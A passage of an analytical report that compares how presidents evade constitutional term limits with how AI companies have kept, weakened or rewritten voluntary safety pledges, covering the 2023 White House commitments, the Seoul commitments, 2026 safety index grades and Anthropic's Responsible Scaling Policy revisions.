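Ginsburg and colleagues concentrated on the 352 leaders who served at least their full time, because a president who loses an election or falls in a coup after three years never has the chance to overstay. Of those, 89 tried to stay and 71 succeeded. The 71 are 11 percent of all the leaders, but that figure understates the risk because it includes those who left early.

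| Out of 100 presidents at the limit | Tried | Succeeded | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginsburg and colleagues, since 1875 | 25 | 20 | 80 |
| Versteeg and colleagues, since 2000, raw counts | 26 | 17 | 83 |
| Versteeg and colleagues, since 2000, as stated | 33 | 22 | 78 |

The two studies have similar results overall, but they overlap after 2000 and so are not fully independent. They differ most clearly in the success rate, which is 80 percent in the older study and 67 percent in the newer one.

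Differences in what the studies count don't explain the gap. Ginsburg and colleagues could not detect limits that a court had reinterpreted, and they only partly captured cases involving loyal successors. They mention Putin's departure in 2008 as one that looks punctual but breaks the spirit of the limit. But without the court and successor cases, the newer survey still has 33 successes in 48 attempts, a rate of 69 percent.

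A more likely explanation is that Ginsburg and colleagues missed some failed attempts. They found 18 but acknowledge that such attempts are hard to see in a sample of this size. A plan that a president quietly dropped in 1890 may have left little record, whereas a similar plan in 2010 would have been in the news. If the older study missed many failures, its success rate is too high and its attempt rate too low. Resistance may also have become more effective since 2000, but these data are not enough to tell.

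Both studies include 40 attempts at amendment, but one covers more than 130 years and the other less than 19. Far more presidents now reach a term limit, so the higher rate of attempts doesn't mean that presidents have become much more ambitious. The political scientist Gideon Maltz, cited in Dixon and Landau's *Constitutional End Games* (2020), found some form of presidential term limit in 87 of 92 presidential and semi-presidential systems between 1992 and 2006.

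In the older study, 15 of the 160 leaders who took office in a democracy and reached the limit overstayed (9 percent), compared with 56 of the 192 who took office in an autocracy (29 percent). Leaders who amended the constitution typically gained about four years, while those who replaced it gained about six and those who suspended it about ten. An amendment may therefore do less damage than the other methods, though presidents such as Rahmon have used one to remove the limit permanently.

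### Cases since 2018

Nayib Bukele of El Salvador has used two of the five routes. The constitution barred him from serving consecutive terms. In May 2021 the legislature, which his party controlled, dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber, and in September their replacements ruled that he could run again. He took leave six months before his term ended, as the ruling required, and won the election of February 2024.

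In January 2025 the legislature gave itself the power to amend the constitution without waiting for the next legislature to ratify the change. On 31 July 2025 it used that power, voting 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election and lengthen the presidential term from five years to six. Under the survey's rules, Bukele got round his term limit in 2024, through the courts. The amendment came well before he would have reached his next limit, in 2029.

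Two presidents whose terms were still running when the survey ended have also stayed in office. Xi Jinping began a third term in March 2023, five years after China removed its limit. Putin was due to leave in 2024, but the final version of the constitutional amendments he proposed in January 2020 disregarded his previous terms, and he won another six years as president in March 2024. When he first proposed the changes, Defense One suggested that he might be planning to move to another office again.

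These three cases don't show that evasion has become more common. They drew attention because the presidents stayed, and the rate of evasion also depends on how many presidents have reached a limit since August 2018 and left office.

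## Why do some presidents leave on time?

A president who wants to amend a term limit needs the votes of other politicians, who have their own careers to consider. *Presidential Term Limit Contravention* (McKie, 2019) covers 221 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who had reached the end of their permitted time. About 30 percent tried to get around the limit, and the trend in electoral competition was the best predictor of what happened. Presidents could abolish the limit where elections were uncompetitive and get one extra term where they were somewhat closer, but their attempts failed where elections were competitive.

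McKie explains this by the interests of the president's own party. If its legislators abolish the term limit and then lose an election, the rival who takes over can stay indefinitely too, with the advantages of office. Legislators who think they might lose therefore have a reason to keep the limit, while those who expect to go on winning don't need it. Defending the limit is also more dangerous when elections are uncompetitive, because a dominant party can threaten to campaign against disloyal legislators or dismiss disloyal judges.

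McKie's *Comparative Continuismo*, an earlier version of the research, covered 207 presidents. It found that elections were less competitive where presidents tried to stay in office and failed than where they never tried, but more competitive than where they succeeded. So presidents who fail have usually misjudged a close contest rather than taken a hopeless gamble.

Term limits often hold without close elections, so close elections can't be the whole explanation. Cassani and Tomini (2023), in *Time to go*, found that term limits survived on about 88 percent of occasions in African democracies and 48 percent in African autocracies. Ambition inside the ruling party is one likely reason, because a president who refuses to leave blocks other members from advancing. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party held power for more than seventy years while regularly replacing its presidents. The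 political scientist Beatriz Magaloni, whom Versteeg and colleagues cite, argues that the ban on re-election let the party offer posts to ambitious members who stayed loyal.

Popular presidents can overcome resistance to relaxing term limits. *Can Anyone Stop the President?* (Corrales, 2016) reviewed 36 cases in Latin America between 1984 and 2016. Presidents usually led the push to relax the limits, and opposition parties led the resistance. The president's approval rating predicted success better than ideology or the share of seats in Congress. Corrales concludes that only ruling parties and sufficiently independent courts can stop a popular president.

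### Colombia, Burkina Faso and Malawi

Colombia's 1991 constitution limited presidents to one term. In December 2004 Congress approved an amendment that allowed Álvaro Uribe a second, and the Constitutional Court upheld it. The judges reasoned that voters would still choose freely and that other institutions could still check the president. Uribe then sought a referendum on a third term, and Congress approved the referendum too.

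On 26 February 2010 the court struck the referendum down. Seven of the nine judges found procedural defects, which the government could perhaps have corrected. Five of them also held that allowing a third term would in effect replace the constitution, which only a constituent assembly could do. Congress and a referendum could only amend it. Uribe stepped down, although some reports had put his approval rating as high as 90 percent.

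Eight days before that ruling, soldiers had overthrown Mamadou Tandja, the president of Niger who replaced the judges when they blocked his referendum. Unions and civil society groups had protested against him, West African governments had suspended Niger from their regional bloc, and the United States and the European Union had frozen aid. Versteeg and colleagues found no court other than Colombia's that had stopped a president, and its ruling worked only because Uribe obeyed it.

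Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso had evaded term limits more often than either man. He took power in a coup in 1987, and in 1997 he removed the limit of two seven-year terms from the constitution. Burkina Faso adopted a new limit of two five-year terms in 2000, but Compaoré successfully argued that his earlier years didn't count, and he won again in 2005 and 2010, which allowed him to stay until 2015. He then began preparing another amendment and seemed to have enough legislators to pass it without a referendum.

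In January 2014 several of Compaoré's prominent allies formed an opposition party. Tens of thousands of people protested during the year, and at the end of October they burned the parliament building. Compaoré withdrew the amendment, but the army forced him to resign. Observers usually credit the protesters, who did prevent the vote, but the defection of his allies and the army's intervention also mattered.

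In Malawi, members of the president's own party helped preserve the presidential term limit. Bakili Muluzi's United Democratic Front lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to abolish the limit. Muluzi bribed influential politicians, manipulated parliamentary rules to remove some opposition members, banned certain public gatherings and sent his party's youth militia to intimidate opponents. The amendment still fell three votes short in July 2002. Eight members of his party had campaigned against it and voted no, and it would have passed if three of them had voted yes.

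Muluzi's faction assumed a milder proposal would attract the missing votes, and about two months later it asked for just one extra term, but support collapsed. Opposition parties that had backed abolishing term limits refused to back the smaller change. Religious groups and donor countries were already against him, and now prominent business people joined them, hoping a different president would give them more government contracts. The bill went to a committee and never came out. Hardly any of these people needed to care about the constitution for its own sake, as long as they would gain from Muluzi's departure.

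### Crowds, parties and courts

Versteeg and colleagues looked at all 15 failed amendment attempts between 2000 and 2018. In 12, the president ran into unexpected resistance. Four of those presidents gave up quickly, while the other eight pressed on, often with harassment and intimidation, and caused serious unrest. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party turned against the amendment.

People who live under an authoritarian government often tell pollsters that they support it when they don't, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Even an experienced president can therefore mistake fear for popularity and fail to foresee resistance. A small protest may then grow quickly once people discover how many others agree with them. When President Horacio Cartes of Paraguay tried to change the constitution in 2017 so he could run again, he had solid majorities in both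 chambers and the support of two opposition parties. Fewer than 3,000 people joined the main protest in the capital, but some of them burned the part of the Congress building where the Senate met. The Catholic Church also opposed the change, and Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run.

This is good evidence that resistance can stop a president, but weaker evidence of how often it does. The count covers only attempts that failed, and some attempts succeeded despite resistance. In Cameroon in 2008, opposition legislators walked out and protests turned into riots. Paul Biya used force, dozens of people died, and the amendment removing the term limit passed. To measure the effect of resistance, one would have to compare the success rates of attempts that met serious resistance and attempts that didn't.

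It is also hard to tell who got a president to leave on time in any one country. Versteeg and colleagues attribute Frederick Chiluba's departure in Zambia to a revolt in his party, while Cassani and Tomini credit a coalition of churches and trade unions with persuading him to give up. They may both be right, since party members notice when churches and unions are angry. Corrales's conclusion that only ruling parties and courts can stop a popular president is also more consistent with these accounts than it first appears, because a popular president is less likely to face large protests.

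Cassani and Tomini compared several possible enforcers of presidential term limits in sub-Saharan Africa. Of the 24 presidents who tried to stay in office, nine failed. In the less democratic countries, a strong opposition usually explained the failure, sometimes with help from inside the ruling party, as in Malawi and Nigeria. In more democratic countries, civil society could stop a president even when opposition parties were weak. Foreign aid for democracy and an independent army mattered less consistently. Their analysis could not explain Burkina Faso in 2014, which shows the limits of using a general model to explain a single revolt.

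### Leaving because others left

The same study covers all 49 occasions between 1997 and 2021 when a president in the region reached a term limit. On 25 of them, the president left without trying to stay. Cassani and Tomini used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that go together with an outcome, rather than estimating each condition's separate effect.

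In about 45 percent of the 25 departures, the president had first come to power through an election and the country's term limit had already held at least once. Cassani and Tomini think elected presidents in such countries expect voters to see an attempt to stay as breaking an established bargain. A history of single-party rule also helped, but only if the president was very old or most neighbouring countries' limits were holding. These ruling parties were used to discussing succession collectively, and a president of nearly eighty has fewer years of power to gain by staying.

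Ghana and Benin had none of these advantages. Jerry Rawlings and Mathieu Kérékou had both taken power by force, neither country had a precedent, and few of their neighbours were setting an example. Both men still left, which Cassani and Tomini attribute to unusually strong democratic institutions.

The share of presidents who left without resisting rose from 43 percent in 1997–2010 to 62 percent in 2011–2021, as one would expect if precedents accumulate. But later presidents may have left for the same reason as the first, such as a strong opposition that is still there ten years later, rather than because of the precedent. The method also has few cases to work with. Six conditions, each present or absent, make 64 possible combinations, more than the 49 occasions in the data. And precedent did not deter Senegal's Abdoulaye Wade, who sought a third term in 2012 and was voted out, even though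 voters had removed his predecessor after a similar manoeuvre.

### A limit that allows a return

Dixon and Landau argue in *Constitutional End Games* that politicians who expect to deal with each other for years have reason to follow the rules, because each may need the protection of those rules later. A president facing a lifetime ban lacks that reason. Obeying means certainly losing office now in return for a limited and uncertain gain in reputation.

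Their solution is to ban only consecutive terms. The president has to leave after one or two terms but may run again once someone else has served. In the earlier example, the limit failed because B, the gain from breaking it, was 10 and the expected penalties were only 9.5. Suppose a president who obeys has a 30 percent chance of serving a later term, also worth 10. Obeying is then worth 3, ignoring the delay, so B falls to 7, which is less than the expected penalties, and the limit holds.

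Dixon and Landau argue that even a temporary absence would protect democracy. Returning presidents have to campaign without the advantages of office, voters may no longer think them indispensable, and others in the party have had time to build their own reputations. But the more an absence weakens former presidents, the less likely they are to return to office, and a president who foresees this has less reason to leave.

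The proposal draws on several countries where limits of this kind have worked, but successes alone can't show how often such limits fail. El Salvador is a counterexample, since Nayib Bukele relied on a new reading of its ban on consecutive terms instead of waiting out one term. A president who controls the legislature and the court risks little by staying, so even a small B may be enough reason to stay.

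Another objection is that a president may leave office but keep power, as Vladimir Putin did while Dmitry Medvedev was president. Dixon and Landau accept that this is a serious problem. They propose limiting proxy rule by relatives and close associates, and giving former presidents incentives to take up non-partisan roles. Most attempts to rule through a stand-in have failed, so the method is less reliable than the Russian case suggests. But a ban on consecutive terms makes it more tempting, because the president needs a loyal substitute for only one term.

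An AI company that agrees to a pause with a stated end is like a president who may later return to office, while one that agrees to a permanent halt is more like a president banned for life. A company should find the pause easier to accept, as long as its rivals won't use that time to take its customers and best researchers.

### What leaving costs

Presidents who leave office lose sources of power, opportunities for personal enrichment and protection from prosecution, according to Fruhstorfer and Hudson's *Costs and benefits of accepting presidential term limits* (2022). Each of these losses raises B. If fear of a trial raises B from 10 to 13, the chance of collective punishment needed to make the president leave rises from 32 to 44 percent.

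There is some evidence that the risk of prosecution matters. Among presidents who succeeded in changing term limits, McKie found that complete abolition was more likely where recent presidents had faced prosecution after leaving office. This makes sense, because one extra term only postpones a trial. But the finding covers only presidents who succeeded, so it doesn't show whether fear of prosecution made them try. Countries that put former presidents on trial may also have more bitter politics, which would give presidents other reasons to stay.

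Immunity and a respected position after office should both encourage presidents to leave on time. A 2016 study of dictatorships by Alexandre Debs, which Versteeg and colleagues cite, found that leaders are more likely to step down if they know they will be treated well afterwards. But an offer of immunity encourages compliance only if the president loses it by overstaying. The amendments that removed Cameroon's term limit in 2008 also protected the president from impeachment for almost anything he did, which made it safer to stay and did nothing to reward leaving.

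An offer of immunity also depends on a promise. The president gives up power first, and the successor decides afterwards whether to honor the bargain, perhaps while voters are demanding a trial. Time inconsistency therefore affects both the limit and the reward for keeping it. Immunity is also morally troubling because it may let a president who stole or killed escape punishment. The argument for it is based on sound reasoning about incentives, but there is little direct evidence on term limits to support it.

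### How much does the wording matter?

Constitutions differ in how hard they make it to change a term limit. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025), a study of countries that democratised in recent decades, compares joint voting on amendments, where two legislative chambers vote as one body, with split voting, where each chamber must approve the amendment separately. The voting rule can decide whether an amendment passes. Suppose a president controls 150 of 200 seats in the lower house and 20 of 50 in the upper house, and an amendment needs a two-thirds majority. Under joint voting, the president has 170 of 250 votes, or 68 percent, and the amendment passes. Under split voting, it fails because the president has only 40 percent of the upper house.

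A demanding threshold like this matters most when the contest is close. McKie finds that failed attempts are borderline cases, which suggests that close contests are fairly common. Muluzi, for example, fell three votes short. The threshold protects much less against a president who can clear it easily, as Paul Kagame did in Rwanda. It can also make a term limit harder to restore. In Togo, an amendment needs four-fifths of the legislature, or two-thirds and a referendum, and this requirement has held up efforts to bring the limit back. Dixon and Landau add that presidents who can't meet a high threshold may turn to the courts or another route.

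Comparing countries with strict and lenient term limits can exaggerate the effect of a limit's wording. A country with independent judges and strong parties may be more likely to adopt a strict limit, and it would also be more likely to enforce a lenient one. The comparison can also understate the effect, because some countries may adopt strict limits when they face a higher risk of presidents trying to stay in power. Paraguay allowed only one term because of its long experience of authoritarian rule, and Tunisia made its limit unamendable after the fall of Zine El Abidine Ben Ali.

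A better test follows one country while the wording of its constitution stays the same. Honduras limited presidents to a single four-year term and barred anyone who advocated changing this from public office. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya on suspicion that he wanted to use a referendum, which Congress and the courts had already blocked, to extend his time in office. Less than six years later, the Supreme Court eliminated the limit. The wording was no weaker than before, but the institutions that had defended the limit were no longer willing to do so.

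GIGA, a German research institute, counts roughly 60 approved reforms of term limits in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa since the late 1990s, as well as failed attempts. It argues that a rule changed this often is not prevailing over shifts in power and preferences. This also supports the finding that limits depend on people willing to defend them, which therefore holds despite the difficulty of comparing unlike countries. Precedent and strict wording also appear to matter, but this is less certain because both may reflect the strength of those same defenders.

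Burkina Faso suggests that the wording of a term limit can force a president who wants to stay to seek an amendment publicly. The limit of two five-year terms didn't stop Compaoré in 2005, because he could claim that his earlier terms didn't count and needed only a favourable reading of the rule. By 2014 even the most generous reading of the same limit didn't allow him another term, so he had to ask parliament for an amendment in public view, and his opponents knew what to oppose and when the vote would take place.

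## Have AI companies done what they pledged?

AI pledges are rarely as easy to check as a limit on a president's terms. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The promise specified no staffing level or budget that would show whether a company had kept it.

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the first signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments. They pledged to have people attack their models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks. They also pledged to guard their model weights, the numbers needed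 to run a copy of a model, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to label audio and images made by AI. The remaining commitments were to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier". If that frontier moves as the industry advances, the pledge never applies to a company that always trails the leader. The September version fixed this by comparing each new model with the company's own best model.

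### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for material the company itself had published by the end of 2024, such as research papers, blog posts and safety policies. A company scored one if this material showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the material fell short or the search found none.

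To score a point for empowering trust and safety teams, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76 percent). The whole group discussed the rest. Most disagreements came from vague wording in the commitments and differences in how much detail companies published.

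OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The average was about 53 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. One passage of the paper gives this average as 22.9 percent, but that can't be right because no company met all three security indicators. The five that scored above zero could therefore have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21 percent.

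The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues doubt the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

Scores differed more by membership of an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, than by signing date. The Forum's six members, all July signatories, had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37 percent, below the September group's average. One company's score isn't conclusive, but it suggests that signing early did little by itself. The Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped its members, but they are also among the richest companies in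 the sample and can afford more staff to document their work.

### What a published document can prove

A company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. Security is the obvious example, because details of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Still, at least one company published enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

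A high score can also be misleading. The researchers excluded leaks and press reports, so a company that published a good policy and secretly ignored it would have received full credit. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or image models passed the labelling indicators automatically, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 percent.

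The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but companies selling models already have a commercial reason to advertise what they can do. To isolate the effect of signing, researchers would have to compare each company's conduct before and after it signed, and find similar companies that never did. Very few such companies exist, because the White House recruited most of the leading American developers.

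Writing for *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Heikkilä found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information, public reporting and letting outsiders report flaws. The two inquiries largely agree, though both relied on what the companies chose to disclose.

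### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed a more definite set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a set of rules that ties a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Each framework would set the level at which risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below that level.

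Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks when they signed, so they had little left to do to meet the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in the days before the French summit. Elon Musk's xAI posted only a draft in time and did not publish a final version until August 2025. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, missed the deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), neither had published a framework by June 2026, 16 months later.

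Most of the leading companies therefore did produce the document, with its promise to stop if a model was too dangerous. But the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of the new rules bind a company only if its rivals behave in a stated way. One reviewer objected that all the developers now excuse themselves from applying their rules strictly when competitors don't do the same.

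### The review of July 2026

*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a public radio item from WBUR, reports on a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public material but also from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, which covered 37 indicators in total. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the grades.

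| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Finding on frameworks and pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Most detailed framework, but weakened its pause pledge |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Can adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Effectively voided its earlier pause pledge |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Retreated from its pause pledge |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | No published framework |
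| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No published framework |
| xAI | F | D | No procedure linking thresholds to release decisions |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | F | F | No published framework |

The grades compare companies with the experts' idea of good practice, not with what each company promised. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for instance, never signed the Seoul commitments, so their lack of a framework doesn't violate them. The experts may also be stricter than others would be. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the review penalizes companies that, like Mistral, let customers download a model and add their own safety controls.

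These objections matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because it rests on a comparison of old and new versions of published documents, which a sceptic can repeat. The companies revised these pledges rather than breaching them. Most attempts to get around presidential term limits have also been made by changing the rules. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

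The review adds that by the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute found that every such proposal required several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on terms that each could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would judge, so a company can endorse this kind of pause for years without ever having to stop.

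### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay on pacing, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the most capable models, internal monitoring, independent audits and supervision by the company's board.

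The Accord is voluntary (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026), so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Trump nevertheless called it "almost like a constitution", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Constitutional term limits have held where legislators, judges or rival politicians stood to gain by defending them, but the Accord gives no comparable group a legal right to enforce it.

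The president could still punish a company that embarrassed him. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, citing national security, within days of its public release. Fear of similar treatment might persuade a company to honour the Accord. But a penalty that depends on the president's mood is a poor substitute for a known consequence of breach, because he may punish a company that kept its word or overlook a breach.

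The first signs of implementation came about nine weeks later. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that a White House task force met the six companies, with Musk's business now represented as SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. As of early December, none of these deadlines had arrived.

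The dates improve on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies carried them out. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, everyone will know it is late. But hiring an auditor is easier than delaying a profitable model because the auditor found a problem. The auditor may also hesitate to report bad news about a client. The Future of Life Institute raised this concern about existing outside tests, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers and that other companies reveal little about whether testers may publish freely.

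It also matters who can read the standard that auditors apply. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described a White House meeting meant to end confusion over how frontier models are regulated, and reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. If auditors judge the six signatories by private rules, employees and customers won't know when a company has fallen short, so it will face little penalty from them.

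### The case for voluntary pledges

Supporters of voluntary pledges can reply that these criticisms compare pledges with ideal laws that don't exist. Governments can get a pledge quickly. President Biden met the heads of four AI companies in May 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and seven companies had signed by July. Congress rarely writes a law in two months, and AI models change considerably in the time it usually takes.

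Pledges are also flexible. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, accept that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and use one approach across countries with different laws. A company that faces legal penalties may focus on safeguards its lawyers can defend, even if others would do more good. When nobody yet knows how to test a model for a particular danger, a legally required test could lock in a bad method.

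Another argument is that pledges let lawmakers see how a rule works before making it law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* presents the White House commitments and companies' partnerships with a federal AI testing centre as a possible basis for a national system. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Washington was considering whether to give the September Accord legal force. Safety frameworks have already gone from voluntary to required in California. A few companies began writing them by choice, and the state now requires large developers to publish them.

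Voluntary promises can outlast official policy. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments companies had made to the Biden administration. They remained on paper, though the officials who had promised to remind companies of them were gone.

The argument that voluntary commitments can be made faster than laws is persuasive, since in 2023 the realistic alternative was no national rule. The argument that they serve as a trial run for legislation is weaker, because lawmakers can learn from a trial only if someone records the results. The 2023 commitments did not require companies to report what they had changed, and 17 months after the first signing, Wang and colleagues could confirm only about half of what they looked for. Flexibility helps companies that want to avoid a safeguard as much as those that want to improve it.

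### Does compliance follow cost?

The inequality B ≤ pL + A implies that companies will keep weakly enforced pledges mainly when they give up little by doing so. If so, their record should get worse as the pledges require them to give up more. The scores from Wang and colleagues allow a rough check.

| What the company pledged | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
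| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every type of risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
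| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The top of the table fits the prediction well. Describing a product's strengths helps sell it, and every company met the second indicator simply by belonging to a government-backed consortium. Keeping most of the promises near the bottom would require a company to spend money, reveal something awkward or give its safety staff power over a launch.

But nobody measured these costs, and some results don't fit an explanation based on cost. Explaining AI to the public is cheap for a large company, yet no company earned the point for it. Rewards for people who report flaws are also affordable and bring good publicity, but the average score for that commitment was only 34 percent. Protecting model weights from theft is expensive, but the weights are a company's most valuable property, so the low scores for security may reflect secrecy more than neglect. Vague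 wording may also have affected the scores, since a company can easily tell whether it has joined a forum but may disagree with the researchers about whether it has empowered its safety team.

The later record more strongly supports the explanation that companies are less likely to keep a pledge when keeping it demands more of them. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time, and five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's review had published one. Fuller versions appeared as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. A company that pauses alone could lose its lead, and all four of the highest-graded companies weakened their promises to do so. These four had the most detailed frameworks and the largest safety efforts, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the change.

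Companies can also make a promise less burdensome by choosing when to carry it out. OpenAI told the institute that some outside testing of its models had finished only after the models were in broad use inside the company. This did not break the White House commitments, which called for testing before public release.

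## What happens when companies can rewrite their own limits?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had replaced it eight times by July 2026. It was the first company to publish such a safety framework, and Williams and Freund count 11 others that have since adopted similar ones in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic keeps a change log, so outsiders can see how its limits changed and how close in time each change was to when a limit would have started to constrain the company.

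### From a duty to pause to an escape clause

The original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections against misuse and theft. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. It also implied a duty to stop developing and deploying more capable models if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without adequate safeguards.

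The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that this escape clause, which Anthropic put in a footnote, made all its commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic did not list it among the most notable changes in the change log.

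The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in July 2026, records changes in both directions.

| Version | In force from | Looser | Stricter or more open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six months between rounds of tests instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping states develop weapons |
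| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | None |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause | Regular reports on overall risk |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | None clearly | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | None | Trustees can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons, with an unclear effect | None clearly |
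| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report |

Some of the early changes followed small breaches. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short of the first version of its safety policy. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do. Others were not designed to show that a model could grow sixfold before reaching a threshold, as the policy required. Version 2.0 then doubled the time between tests and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic explained that rushed tests were worse tests and that nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. These are good reasons, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, but it still loosened two requirements after failing to meet them.

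The timing of the May 2025 change makes it look worse. The ASL-3 security standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic amended a footnote, effective 14 May, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time.

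Anthropic argued that the main biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. That may be correct, but the argument didn't depend on anything discovered that May. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes as an insider the confusion over what ASL-3 security meant. Some people at Anthropic had thought it should stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. So the amendment brought the standard closer to what Anthropic could achieve by the release date.

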